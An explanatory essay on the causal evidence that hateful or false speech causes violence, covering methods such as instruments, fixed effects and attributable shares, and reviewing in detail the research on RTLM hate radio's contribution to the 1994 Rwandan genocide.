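# Does online speech cause offline violence? The causal evidence and the standard it should meet

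## What would it take to show that speech caused violence?

Economists, political scientists, criminologists and computer scientists study whether words that denigrate a group, or spread false stories about it, lead people to attack its members. Many laws and platform rules rest on the assumption that hateful or false posts lead to assaults, arson and killing. The research behind that assumption is fairly thin. *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (Founta and Specia, 2021) tabulated eleven studies of cause and effect in online hostility. Only two had hate crime as their outcome, and both were by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz.

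Claiming that speech caused violence means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or places without the speech. Statisticians write Y(1) for the number of attacks in a town if the speech circulates there and Y(0) for the number if it does not. The effect on that town is Y(1) − Y(0). No town can both have and lack the speech in the same week, so researchers can observe only one of the two numbers and have to estimate the other from other towns or weeks.

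A hypothetical country has 1,000 towns, one social network and a minority of recent migrants. In some towns, posts against the migrants circulate widely. These exposed towns have 30 attacks on migrants per 100 towns each year, and the other towns have 10. The difference of 20 is a correlation. It equals the effect of the posts only if the exposed towns would also have had 10 attacks per 100 towns without the posts.

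### Four claims that people run together

Public argument about speech and violence tends to slide between four claims:

1. People who carried out attacks had read or written hateful speech.
2. A medium or platform raised the amount of violence.
3. A particular kind of message raised it.
4. A ranking system or an AI tool raised it beyond what would have happened without that system or tool.

Evidence about what attackers read is the easiest to get, since investigators search their phones. It means little without knowing how common the same reading is among people who attack nobody, which is the base rate. Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, surveyed 2,108 members of the general population and compared the results with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists. The terrorists showed signs of exposure to extremism more often, but no single factor predicted violent extremism.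 Even a real difference would not show that the reading came first, because a person already drawn to violence may look for violent material. New jihadists are also very rare. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, puts the rate in Western countries at about 3 new global jihadists per 100 million people a year. If one person in a hundred read jihadist material, and all three recruits were among the readers, the other 999,997 readers would not have become jihadists that year.

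If attacks fall whenever a social media platform goes down, that suggests the platform contributes to violence, but it doesn't show that hateful posts are the cause. People also use the platform to share addresses, meeting times and offers of a lift to a demonstration, and losing any of these might explain the fall. Nor would a rise in attacks during outages show that hateful posts are harmless. The posts could still cause violence on a platform that reduces it overall, for instance by keeping young men at home in the evening.

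Claims about AI need another comparison. Suppose the posts account for 20 of the 30 attacks per 100 exposed towns, and the network ranks posts by predicted reaction. To measure the ranking system's effect, we should compare it with a feed that shows the same posts in chronological order. If that feed would have led to 25 attacks, the ranking accounts for 5, and the posts would have caused the other 15 under either feed. Amplification is an increase in the reach or persuasive force of speech due to a ranking system or an AI tool. The marginal effect of AI is the violence that occurs with an AI system minus the violence that would occur with the tools people already had. Amplification can be large while the marginal effect is zero, if the extra readers would never attack anyone.

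### Shared causes, reverse causation and chance

When speech and violence rise together, a third factor may drive both. Suppose a reception centre for asylum seekers opens in one of the invented towns. Residents post angrily about it, and a few people throw stones at it. Posts and attacks both rise that month, even if none of the stone-throwers has an account. Real events can have the same effect. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018) note in *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* that hate speech and hate crime both tend to increase after "trigger" events such as terrorist attacks.

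Reverse causation is the possibility that violence produces the speech. Olteanu and colleagues set out to measure this effect. They chose 13 attacks from 2016 and 2017, eight Islamist and five Islamophobic, and collected 107 million tweets and 45 million Reddit messages that matched a long list of hateful and counter-hateful terms. For each term, they predicted how many messages would have appeared in the week after an attack if it had not happened. They based the prediction on the eleven weeks before the attack, comparable periods at other times, and series that the attacks did not seem to affect, such as the daily volume of news. Their estimate of the attack's effect is the difference between the observed and predicted numbers of messages.

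Use of terms that promoted violence against Muslims and Arabs, or intimidated them, rose by 10.1 on Twitter (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 18.9) and by 6.2 on Reddit (3.9 to 8.4). Use of terms that were only offensive rose less. The pattern was not consistent after Islamophobic attacks, and after the 2017 shooting in Olathe, Kansas, use of the severe terms declined on both platforms. The direction of these changes is more informative than their size, because the researchers added 1,000 to every daily count to steady the sparser series. The figures are therefore not percentage changes in the number of messages. A term that went from 50 messages a day to 150 would register a rise of under 10 percent.

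Olteanu and colleagues took their findings as support for worries about a feedback loop between offline violence and online hate, but their data cover only the effect of violence on speech. In *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?*, Scharwächter and Müller (2020) objected that the study's prediction method suits single, controlled interventions, and they regarded its combined effects as exploratory. Their own test, on 17 Islamist attacks from 2015 to 2017, looked only at the timing of spikes in the hashtag #stopislam. Within a week of 90 percent of the attacks, use of the hashtag passed a level reached on only 15 percent of days. Many of those posts condemned the hashtag, and the researchers concede that they have not ruled out shared causes. Still, two different methods suggest that attacks may lead to online hate, and anyone who presents a chart of posts and attacks rising together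 has to address the possibility that the attacks came first.

The remaining alternative explanation is chance. Scharwächter and Müller ran the same test on *kafir*, an Arabic word for unbeliever that jihadists use against their enemies, with 32 different definitions of a spike. Under some definitions, the match between attacks and spikes fell outside the range that chance would normally produce, and a researcher who reported only one of these could have claimed a discovery. But a test of all 32 together found no reliable association.

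### How researchers look for a fair comparison

An identification strategy is the argument that a study has measured a cause and not just a correlation. Many start with fixed effects, which are terms in a regression that remove everything constant about a place or common to all places in a given week. One of the invented towns is a rough port with many attacks and many angry posts every year. In one week, a terrorist attack abroad stirs up the whole country equally. Neither can create a false result if the regression has fixed effects for towns and weeks, because the researcher is then testing whether a town has more attacks than is usual for that town when it has more posts than usual, after allowing for the national mood. But these fixed effects don't remove the influence of the reception centre, which changes one town at one moment, or of local trends. In simulations for *Spurious Weather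 Effects* (2015), a paper on rainfall as a research tool, standard tests found nonexistent effects in up to 99 percent of cases when nearby places shared both weather and trends.

A natural experiment is an event or natural feature, such as a hill or a server failure, that exposes some people and not others almost at random. The study of Rwandan hate radio relies on hills that blocked the signal, and the study of Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany relies on internet and Facebook outages. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, points out that nobody has drawn lots in such cases and the researcher does not know how likely each unit was to receive the treatment. She imagines a fan blowing at a stack of applications in alphabetical order. Chance decides which ones land on the floor, but those at the top are more likely to fall, and surnames correlate with ethnicity. Likewise, a network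 fault that hits old cables in the invented country will hit poor towns. A natural experiment does have a clear before and after, so researchers can check whether the two groups of towns already differed.

Often the hill or fault changes exposure only partly. Researchers then use it as an instrument, which means they assume it affects violence only by changing exposure. Suppose half the 1,000 towns have a clear mobile signal and half lie behind hills. The posts circulate widely in 70 percent of the towns with a clear signal and in 30 percent of the towns behind hills. The towns with a clear signal suffer 24 attacks per 100 towns a year, and the towns behind hills suffer 16. A difference of 40 points in exposure goes with 8 extra attacks per 100 towns, so the estimated effect of full exposure is 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20 extra attacks per 100 towns a year.

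That division is valid only if the hill, outage or other instrument affects violence solely through exposure to the speech, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Hills can violate it because they also make roads worse. If 4 of the 8 extra attacks come from outsiders who drive in easily across the plain, the true effect is 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10, and the researcher's estimate is twice that. The error grows when the instrument is weak. If the hills had shifted exposure by only 4 points, those same 4 attacks would have added 4 ÷ 0.04, or 100, to the estimate.

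Data alone cannot prove the exclusion restriction, but they can cast doubt on it. Many researchers studying conflict have used rainfall as an instrument for income. Heather Sarsons's working paper "Rainfall and Conflict" looked at Indian districts downstream from dams, where income depends much less on rain. Rain still predicted riots there, which suggests that it affects violence through something other than income. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) re-ran 70 instrument designs from 67 published articles. In 68 of them the instrument gave a larger estimate than a plain regression, and in 24 it was at least five times larger. This is odd, because researchers usually use an instrument when they fear that the plain regression overstates the effect. Lal and colleagues attribute the larger estimates mainly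 to weak instruments together with assumptions that fail.

An instrument also yields an estimate only for the places whose exposure it changes. If the instrument is hills that block a radio signal, the estimate does not cover a town next to the mast, which receives the signal anyway. Even a flawless study of one country can leave open whether its result holds in another place, time or medium, which is known as external validity.

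All these designs need some measure of exposure, but researchers rarely know who read what, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something unobserved, such as radio reception for listening. *Conspiracy to Commit* (2025), a study of hate crime in Michigan, used the volume of Google searches as a proxy for public demand for conspiracy theories. That measure counts a worried teacher's search the same as a believer's. Random noise of that sort usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. A proxy that also tracks something else, as signal strength may track wealth, can make an effect appear where none exists.

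### Large effects and small shares

Even a correct estimate of how much exposure raises the risk of violence is easy to misread, because the share of violence attributable to the speech also depends on how many people are exposed. If the estimate is right, this attributable share is the fraction of all violence that would not have occurred without the speech. Epidemiologists calculate it with a formula that Morton Levin published in 1953. If *p* is the proportion of people exposed and *R* is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the rest, the share is *p*(*R* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)].

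In the invented country, assume now that the posts do cause the whole gap between exposed and unexposed towns, and vary the number of exposed towns:

| Exposed towns (of 1,000) | Effect on attacks in those towns | Attacks a year, whole country | Attacks without the posts | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | tripled | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | tripled | 104 | 100 | 3.8% |
| 500 | up by a fifth | 110 | 100 | 9.1% |

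Hateful posts triple attacks in both of the first two rows, but in the second, removing every post would prevent 4 attacks out of 104. The weak effect in the last row does more harm than the strong one above it because it reaches 25 times as many towns. *Population attributable fraction* (Rezende and Eluf, 2016) makes this point about disease. The calculation also assumes that the violence happens where the posts are. If men from exposed towns drive to unexposed towns to attack people, the unexposed towns no longer show how many attacks would happen without the posts.

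### Why rare violence is hard to study

Without the posts, the 20 exposed towns would have averaged 2 attacks a year between them. If attacks happen independently of one another, chance alone will produce 4 or more in about one year in seven, and a newspaper could report that attacks had doubled. Copycat attacks, which come in clusters, would make the count vary even more.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, and it is low when attacks are rare. Suppose the posts raise attacks in the 20 towns by half, from an average of 2 a year to an average of 3. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent, the usual standard, a researcher with one year of data would need to see at least 6 attacks, which happens in about 8 percent of years. In those years, the researcher will report that attacks at least tripled, though the posts' true effect is a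 rise of half. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, and it is a reason to be more suspicious of a large estimate based on a handful of attacks than of a modest one based on thousands. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with 6 percent power, in which statistically significant results overstated the true effect nearly tenfold on average and about one in four had the wrong sign.

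In medicine the remedy would be a randomised trial, which assigns treatment by lottery so that the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Here, as Founta and Specia observe, such a trial would mean deliberately exposing people to hateful material. It could also show that the material caused violence only if somebody got hurt, and the victims would be outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Withholding hateful posts from randomly chosen people is easier to defend, but the violence is too rare to measure easily. At Sageman's rate, a trial with a million people in each group would expect 0.03 new jihadists a year in the ordinary group. Even if exposure doubled the risk, 100 million people per group would yield only about 6 against 3. Hate crimes are more common, but still rare per person. People in the group without the posts would also hear about the posts from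 neighbours in the other group.

For these reasons, experimenters mostly measure outcomes other than violence. Braddock (2019), in *A Brief Primer on Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Methods*, accepts that terrorist violence is too rare to serve as an outcome and recommends testing changes in beliefs and attitudes, reasoning that people who hold extremist views are in some cases at greater risk of acting on them. How many of them ever do has to be estimated separately, from the same small number of attacks.

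## Did hate radio increase the killing in Rwanda?

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, along with many Hutus who opposed the killing. Courts later prosecuted about half a million people for taking part. Researchers therefore have many cases to study, but it is hard to tell what the radio broadcasts added, because the government, the army and the militias were already organising the violence that the broadcasts encouraged.

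Hutu hard-liners with close ties to the government founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993. It won a large audience with popular music, gossip and call-in shows. Its presenters called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches, and accused them of conspiring with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a Tutsi-led rebel army that had invaded from Uganda in 1990. On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists took over the government within days, and RTLM broadcast on its behalf. Presenters now called for the extermination of the Tutsis and described killing them as self-defence. Sometimes they told listeners where to find particular people, or read out the number plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. The broadcasts continued until the rebels won the war in July, and an international tribunal later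 convicted the station's founders.

### Comparing villages behind different hills

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how many people joined the killing because of RTLM. Nobody had recorded who listened, so he used predicted reception as a proxy. RTLM had two transmitters, a 1,000-watt one on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. He entered their positions, heights and power, along with a digital map of the terrain, into software that broadcasting engineers use. The software divided the country into cells 90 metres square and predicted whether an ordinary receiver would pick up the station in each. His measure of exposure is the share of a village's area with a predicted signal. That share was 10 percent in the median village and zero in more than a fifth of villages.

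He measures violence by the number of people prosecuted in each village's *gacaca* court, a local court that the post-genocide government set up to try these crimes. About 77,000 people faced charges in the legal category for organisers, leaders and members of armed groups, which he calls militia violence. Another 433,000 faced charges as ordinary killers and attackers, which he calls individual violence. Village names differ between sources, and some villages share a name, so he could match the data for only 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. The missing villages make his estimates less precise, but would bias them only if the matching failed in places where radio and violence had an unusual relationship.

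The main regression is:

log(prosecutions) = β × share of village with reception + controls + commune effect + error

Because the outcome is a logarithm, β measures a proportional change in the number of perpetrators. He added one to every village's prosecution count because 20 villages had no prosecutions and zero has no logarithm. Villages belonged to districts called communes. The sample contains 128 communes, with about eight villages in each.

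Simply comparing villages with strong and weak signals would mislead, because RTLM's founders probably chose transmitter sites to reach as many sympathetic Hutus as possible. Coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived. The rebels also advanced from the north, stopping the killing as they went. Both facts could hide a real effect of the radio. Yanagizawa-Drott controls for each village's location, distance from the nearest transmitter, average altitude and variation in altitude. He also uses commune fixed effects to remove the influence of anything that villages in the same commune had in common.

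Suppose two villages in one commune are equally far from the transmitter on Mount Muhe, at the same height and in equally rugged country, but a ridge stands between one of them and the mountain. The ridge makes their reception differ, and its location has nothing to do with the Tutsis, so the study treats the difference as chance. Comparing villages within communes leaves less variation to study, because the commune fixed effects alone account for 72 percent of the variation in coverage. The standard deviation of coverage falls from 23 percentage points across all villages to about 12 within communes.

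To check whether ridges blocked reception effectively at random within communes, Yanagizawa-Drott used the same regression to test whether reception predicted features of the villages, and found that it did not. But his data on ethnicity, literacy and wealth exist only for whole communes, so he could not test whether villages with a signal had more Tutsi residents than nearby villages without one, which is probably the difference that would matter most.

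The exclusion restriction is harder to check, because a ridge that blocks a radio signal can also slow militiamen travelling by road. Yanagizawa-Drott addresses part of this problem in some regressions by controlling for distance to the nearest main road and the nearest major town, and the estimate hardly changes.

### What the signal added

Villages with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than villages with none. Those figures rely heavily on extrapolation, because only 104 of the 1,065 villages had a signal in even half their area. Yanagizawa-Drott prefers to report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, which raised participation by 12 to 13 percent. The increase was 13 to 14 percent for militia violence and 10 to 11 percent for individual violence. The estimate for individual violence is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard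 than usual, so it could be due to chance.

Reception of the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, served as a placebo test. It did not predict prosecutions, and the estimate for RTLM stayed about the same when both stations were in the regression. This is evidence against the possibility that villages with good radio reception had more prosecutions for some reason unrelated to RTLM's programmes, such as the new Tutsi-led government's postwar broadcasts on Radio Rwanda encouraging witnesses to come forward.

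Yanagizawa-Drott takes this as a sign that RTLM's inflammatory content was responsible. *Studying “Radio Machete”* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019), a review of research on the Rwandan broadcasts, gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that moderates gradually left Radio Rwanda, that the two stations were airing similarly extreme material by the time the genocide began, and that they sometimes shared frequencies. If so, Radio Rwanda was not a harmless placebo.

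The stations still differed in ways that might explain the result. Listeners trusted RTLM but were suspicious of Radio Rwanda, and internal power struggles had paralysed Radio Rwanda in the opening weeks. On the morning after the president's death, it apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported the news. RTLM may have had more influence because people believed it, or because it was the first to tell them what was happening. The study is therefore better evidence that RTLM increased the violence than that its hateful messages did, since villages that received those messages also received its news, music and directions to people's hiding places.

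Even with the Radio Rwanda placebo test, hills could still have reduced both RTLM reception and violence by blocking the signal and making villages harder to reach by lorry from Kigali. Reception of the two stations was uncorrelated after controls, so the ridges that blocked Radio Rwanda's eight transmitters were mostly not the ridges that blocked RTLM's two.

### From villages to a national total

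Yanagizawa-Drott's best-known estimate, that RTLM was responsible for about a tenth of the participation in the genocide, depends on his finding that militia violence in a village rose with radio reception in nearby villages. When the share of people with reception in other villages within 10 kilometres was 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, a village had 48 percent more militia prosecutions. Reception between 10 and 20 kilometres away made no difference, and individual violence did not rise with reception in nearby villages.

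The French journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed killers who said that militiamen drove in from surrounding areas, led the larger hunts and pressured local men to keep up. Broadcasts could in this way have led to killing even in villages with no signal.

A hypothetical village illustrates the calculation behind the national total. It had 100 militia perpetrators, and RTLM's signal covered a fifth of its area and a fifth of the people living nearby. The coefficient on a village's own reception is 0.505, so without its own reception this village would have had 100 × e^(−0.505 × 0.2), or about 90 perpetrators. The coefficient on nearby reception is 2.04, so removing that too lowers the number to about 60. RTLM would then account for 40 of the 100 perpetrators, 30 of them because of reception in nearby villages.

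Yanagizawa-Drott made this calculation for every village in the sample and scaled the result up to the whole country. To allow for uncertainty, he repeated it 500 times with coefficients drawn at random around his estimates. The averages, after rounding, were:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 (6,000 direct, 16,000 from spillovers) | 29% |
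| Individual | 433,000 | about 28,000 | 6.5% |
| All | 510,000 | about 51,000 | 9.9% |

Although full reception had a large effect, the attributable share is modest because the signal reached only about a fifth of the population. Spillovers account for nearly three-quarters of the militia figure. Without them, the total falls to about 34,000 people, or just under 7 percent.

The spillover estimate could be an artefact of errors in the signal map. If the software wrongly predicts that a village has no signal, a good signal next door suggests that the village really had one. The effect of the village's own radios would then be mistaken for that of its neighbours' radios. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how large this bias could be. An engineering study implied that about 80 percent of the variation in predicted reception is real. With that much error and no true spillovers, the coefficient on nearby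 reception would be about 0.16, or 0.42 if only 40 percent were real. His estimate is 2.04, and the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.53, so errors of this kind are unlikely to explain it.

But that interval is very wide. In the invented village, nearby radios could account for between about 10 and about 50 of the 100 perpetrators. The estimate also rests on a less local comparison than the direct effect does. An average commune had about ten villages, while the population within 10 kilometres of a village equalled that of about twenty. Two villages in the same commune therefore share most of their neighbours, and the estimate has to come from the neighbours they do not share. For both reasons, it is reasonable to trust the 6,000 more than the 16,000.

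The national total also depends on the assumption that militias who crossed into the next village added to the killing rather than just moving it. The *gacaca* courts tried crimes where they took place, so a militia that killed people in another village would raise the count there. If the same men would otherwise have killed as many people at home, the radio changed where the violence happened without increasing it.

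Other omissions make the estimate too low. If the head of a commune heard RTLM and sent armed men to all its villages, the commune fixed effects would remove the resulting violence from the estimate. They would also remove any violence that occurred because the station had emboldened hard-liners in the capital, whose orders went everywhere. Separately, the calculation assumes that nobody would have replaced RTLM, but Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that political leaders might have found a substitute.

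### Did people listen where the signal was?

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning reanalyses the village data and argues that reception is a poor proxy for listening. Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people who carried radios to the fields, played them in bars and at bus stops, and gathered around a neighbour's set, and Rwandans did much the same. They also farmed on slopes, where reception is better than in the valley bottoms. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what RTLM had said.

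Danning gives the example of two villages in Runyinya commune. Reception covered about 5 percent of Vumbi and 13 percent of Kibingo. If residents of both villages worked on high ground during the day, they may have heard similar amounts of RTLM.

Some of his evidence is weaker. He suspects that the reception data miss many listeners, because 34 percent of Rwandan households owned a radio although RTLM's signal reached only 20 percent of the population. But people also bought radios to hear Radio Rwanda and foreign stations, so a household could easily own one without being able to receive RTLM.

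Later evidence from Rwanda suggests that predicted reception is related to listening. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, studied how Radio Rwanda's reconciliation broadcasts affected relations between Hutus and Tutsis, and they too predicted reception from the terrain. In a telephone survey of 154 participants from 48 villages, people in villages with a predicted signal were more likely to listen regularly. Blouin and Mukand also cite figures that support Danning's account of listening as mobile and sociable. As many as a fifth of Rwandans listened mainly outside their homes, and nearly everyone listened regularly even though 28 percent had no radio. The survey covers a different station some twenty years after the genocide, so it cannot show how closely listening followed reception in 1994.

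Even if Danning is right about listening habits, Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is not necessarily too high. If people without a signal at home heard RTLM at the market, reception at home only partly determined their exposure. The weaker the link between reception and listening, the more the study understates the effect of listening.

The national total would be too low as well. In calculating it, Yanagizawa-Drott assumes that RTLM had no influence on a village if neither it nor its neighbours had a signal. If people in such villages heard the station anyway, some of the violence he treats as unrelated to the radio was due to it.

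Danning suggests one way predicted reception might be correlated with something else that causes violence. By the early 1990s, a government resettlement programme had moved most rural households to hillsides or valley bottoms. Their choice may have depended on the terrain, which also affects the predicted signal. That could bias the estimate, but he does not show that it did, or in which direction. His main objection, that people without a signal at home listened elsewhere, is a reason to think the true effect was larger.

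### Does a cause have to improve prediction?

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps predict how many perpetrators it had. He split the villages at random into four groups, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three of them and used it to predict violence in the fourth. He did this for each group in turn and averaged the results over 100 random splits. He then repeated the test without the reception variable.

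The score he used is the chance that the model correctly identifies which of two randomly chosen villages had more perpetrators. Guessing would score 0.5. For all violence the model scored 0.644 with radio reception and 0.645 without it. For militia violence it scored 0.637 either way, and for individual violence 0.641 with reception and 0.635 without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

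In the article, Danning infers that either reception is a poor proxy for listening or listening did not increase participation. He goes further in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary for his employer, FIRE, writing that a variable that adds nothing to the prediction is unlikely to be a cause. That inference fails when the variable's effect is small compared with the effects of other differences between villages.

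On Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, the 8-point gap in radio reception between Kibingo and Vumbi would give Kibingo about 4 percent more perpetrators, other things being equal. The number of Tutsis in each village, the attitude of local officials and when the rebels arrived could change the count several times over, so knowing each village's reception would almost never change anyone's guess about which had more perpetrators.

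The same point holds for the whole sample. With about a thousand villages, a variable that explains only 0.4 percent of the variation in violence will be close to the threshold of statistical significance. Adding it to a model that ranks villages correctly 64 percent of the time would not visibly change that figure. The model also has to estimate the variable's effect from three-quarters of the data, and the error in that estimate cancels part of the small gain.

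So we should expect roughly Danning's result whether the radio had the effect that Yanagizawa-Drott reports or none at all. The result does show that reception would have been useless for forecasting where the worst violence would occur. The original finding is also close to the limit of what can be detected with 1,065 villages. Danning's test does not address the larger part of the militia estimate, because the variable he removed measured a village's own reception, not its neighbours'.

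### Nothing at the level of communes

Nyseth Brehm (2017), in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, compared 142 communes by the number of people killed in each, which ranged from 100 to 55,000. She found more killing near the centre of the country, where the extremists were strongest, and in places with low rates of marriage and formal employment. According to Danning, she found no significant association between RTLM coverage and killing, even after accounting for radio ownership.

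The two findings are compatible because the studies use different parts of the variation in radio coverage. Yanagizawa-Drott discards the differences between communes because the station's founders may have chosen which regions to reach. The other study compares communes, so it relies on those differences. Coverage was best in the north, where there were fewer Tutsis to attack and the rebels arrived early, so this comparison could easily miss a real effect. An effect that accounts for a tenth of the violence would also be hard to detect with only 142 communes, whose death tolls differ by a factor of several hundred.

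Her result is harder to reconcile with the spillovers. If reception in one village increased militia violence throughout the surrounding area, its effect should be greater for a whole commune than for a single village. Yanagizawa-Drott's coefficient implies that 20 percentage points more coverage in the neighbourhood would mean about 50 percent more militia perpetrators. Militias probably did most of the killing, so an increase that large should have had some visible effect on the number of deaths. The regional differences may have hidden that effect, but we cannot assume that they did.

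### Counting perpetrators instead of deaths

Prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part. Where the radio led to more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Local courts may also have differed in how readily they brought charges. That would bias the estimate only if those differences were correlated with how well RTLM had been received in each area, and RTLM had been off the air for years when the courts began work.

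The label "militia violence" is also imprecise. Danning notes that the legal category covered officials, people who had incited others and people accused of rape or sexual torture, as well as members of organised groups. Yanagizawa-Drott judges that in most villages it meant local militiamen.

He used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 as a measure that did not depend on courts. It covered about 2,400 households in 332 villages and asked women how many children they had borne and how many had died. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children. The association held only for households that had lived in the same village during the genocide, and the children who died were mainly sons, which is consistent with the killers' targeting of males. This is valuable support because prosecutors had no influence on the answers. But the survey did not record how the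 children died, and it included only mothers who had survived. Most of these mothers must have been Hutu, so some of the dead may have been young men who died in the war or in reprisals.

Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, but the evidence doesn't establish a death toll. His estimate assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. If militias killed more people per member than civilians did, and the radio mostly mobilised militias, the true number would be higher. But that argument relies on the spillovers, which are the least certain part of the study.

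### What the killers said

Researchers who interviewed perpetrators have generally given radio a smaller role. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, condensed from his 2007 article, the political scientist Straus tested the popular belief that RTLM sparked the genocide and turned ordinary people into killers. He first looked at when the violence started. If RTLM had set it off, violence should have begun first where people could hear the station.

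He knew when violence began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes but had no reliable map of the signal, so he tried four guesses at its range. None closely matched the areas where violence began early. The best guess came from a radio technician who testified at the trial of RTLM's founders. Most areas within that range saw violence early, but so did many outside it. According to Danning, Nyseth Brehm's doctoral dissertation did find that violence started earlier in communes with better coverage, but regional differences make this result hard to interpret, as they do her result on killing.

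The technician also said that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt transmitter in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott, using figures from Rwanda's broadcasting agency, treats it as ten times stronger than Kigali's. If the technician was right, many western villages that have a signal on Yanagizawa-Drott's map had none.

Straus also looked at when RTLM aired its most extreme material. Most of the killing took place between 6 April and early May, but the broadcasts that the tribunal quoted in its judgment mostly date from 13 May or later, when the government was losing the war and the station was becoming more virulent. The tribunal listed only about ten cases in which people attacked a person or place that RTLM had named. Straus observes that even 200 such cases would be a tiny fraction of the violence.

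But Straus has little evidence about the early weeks. Of the 34 translated transcripts he used, only four came from the period of heaviest killing, and eleven had no date. Richards and colleagues later found 251 RTLM transcripts in the original Kinyarwanda, 147 of them with no translation online. Mary Kimani, who analysed 72 transcripts, also concluded that RTLM grew more extreme over time, so Straus may well be right about the trend. Even so, the earlier, less hateful broadcasts could still have had an effect, since a report in April that the government wanted Tutsis dead may have done more to increase the killing than any insult.

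The timing does matter for how much jamming RTLM could have achieved. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam the station during the genocide, and the United States decided against it. Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent is measured against a counterfactual in which RTLM never reached anyone. Jamming from mid-May would have prevented far less, because most of the victims were dead by then.

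Straus's best-known evidence is his 2002 survey of 210 men and women, sampled at random in 15 prisons, who had confessed to taking part and been sentenced. Most said they joined after someone approached them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. Nobody named radio as the most important reason. When Straus asked directly whether radio had led them to take part, 85 percent of the 176 who answered said no.

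Other interviewers heard similar accounts. Charles Mironko spoke to 100 perpetrators, many of whom had not listened to RTLM but had picked up its messages from other people. Lee Ann Fujii concluded that social ties determined how people responded to the genocide. Omar McDoom found that perpetrators tended to live in the same households and neighbourhoods as other perpetrators. In Maraba commune, where he did his research, the killing began almost two weeks after the president's death and one day after the new president visited. Within four days most of the local Tutsis were dead. But as Danning points out, Maraba had rather poor reception, so what happened there is weak evidence about places where people could hear RTLM well.

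### Can both be right?

Yanagizawa-Drott's finding does not conflict with Straus's interviews, in which 85 percent of perpetrators denied that the radio had led them to take part. Yanagizawa-Drott claims that about 10 percent of perpetrators would not have taken part without RTLM, and the other 15 percent of Straus's respondents said that the radio had led them to do so.

Straus's interviews and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate do not confirm each other either, because they measure different things. A man who joined the killing when a neighbour came to his door would tell Straus that the radio had nothing to do with it, but if RTLM had prompted the neighbour, Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent would include that man. Another man might blame the radio for something he would have done anyway. Prisoners also have reasons to present themselves as obedient or misled, and Straus asked about radio in general,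 not only RTLM.

The minority who blamed the radio had committed more violence than the others and were more often leaders. Straus warns that the most violent people may have been drawn to RTLM because of views they already held. Still, if the station mobilised a few local leaders, who then went from house to house, that would explain both the answers he collected and the excess militia violence around villages with reception.

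Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post about an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, makes a related point. Straus mainly contends that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. An estimate of what reception added cannot refute that, because every village in the comparison was in a country where the authorities were organising a genocide. Straus's article was republished as a book chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), which still concluded that radio had "conditional and marginal effects". An attributable share of 7 or 10 percent fits that description, though in a genocide it could still mean tens of thousands of deaths.

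By Yanagizawa-Drott's own estimates, about 90 percent of the participation would have happened without RTLM, which rules out the popular idea that Rwandans killed mainly because of the radio. The evidence that RTLM increased the violence is still reasonably good. Reception predicts both prosecutions and the deaths of children, and the best-known objection to using prosecutions as a proxy for participation implies that the true effect is larger than estimated. The exact share of participation due to RTLM is much less certain.

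### A wartime station and a social platform

These findings may not apply to social media, because RTLM's broadcasts carried the authority of people who controlled the army, which an ordinary user's post lacks. Listeners learned that the state would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that it would treat Hutus who refused as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was real, as soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the new government. Greed or fear might have led listeners with no particular hatred of Tutsis to join in. In most countries, by contrast, a person who reads a call on social media to attack migrants knows that the police will arrest those who obey it.

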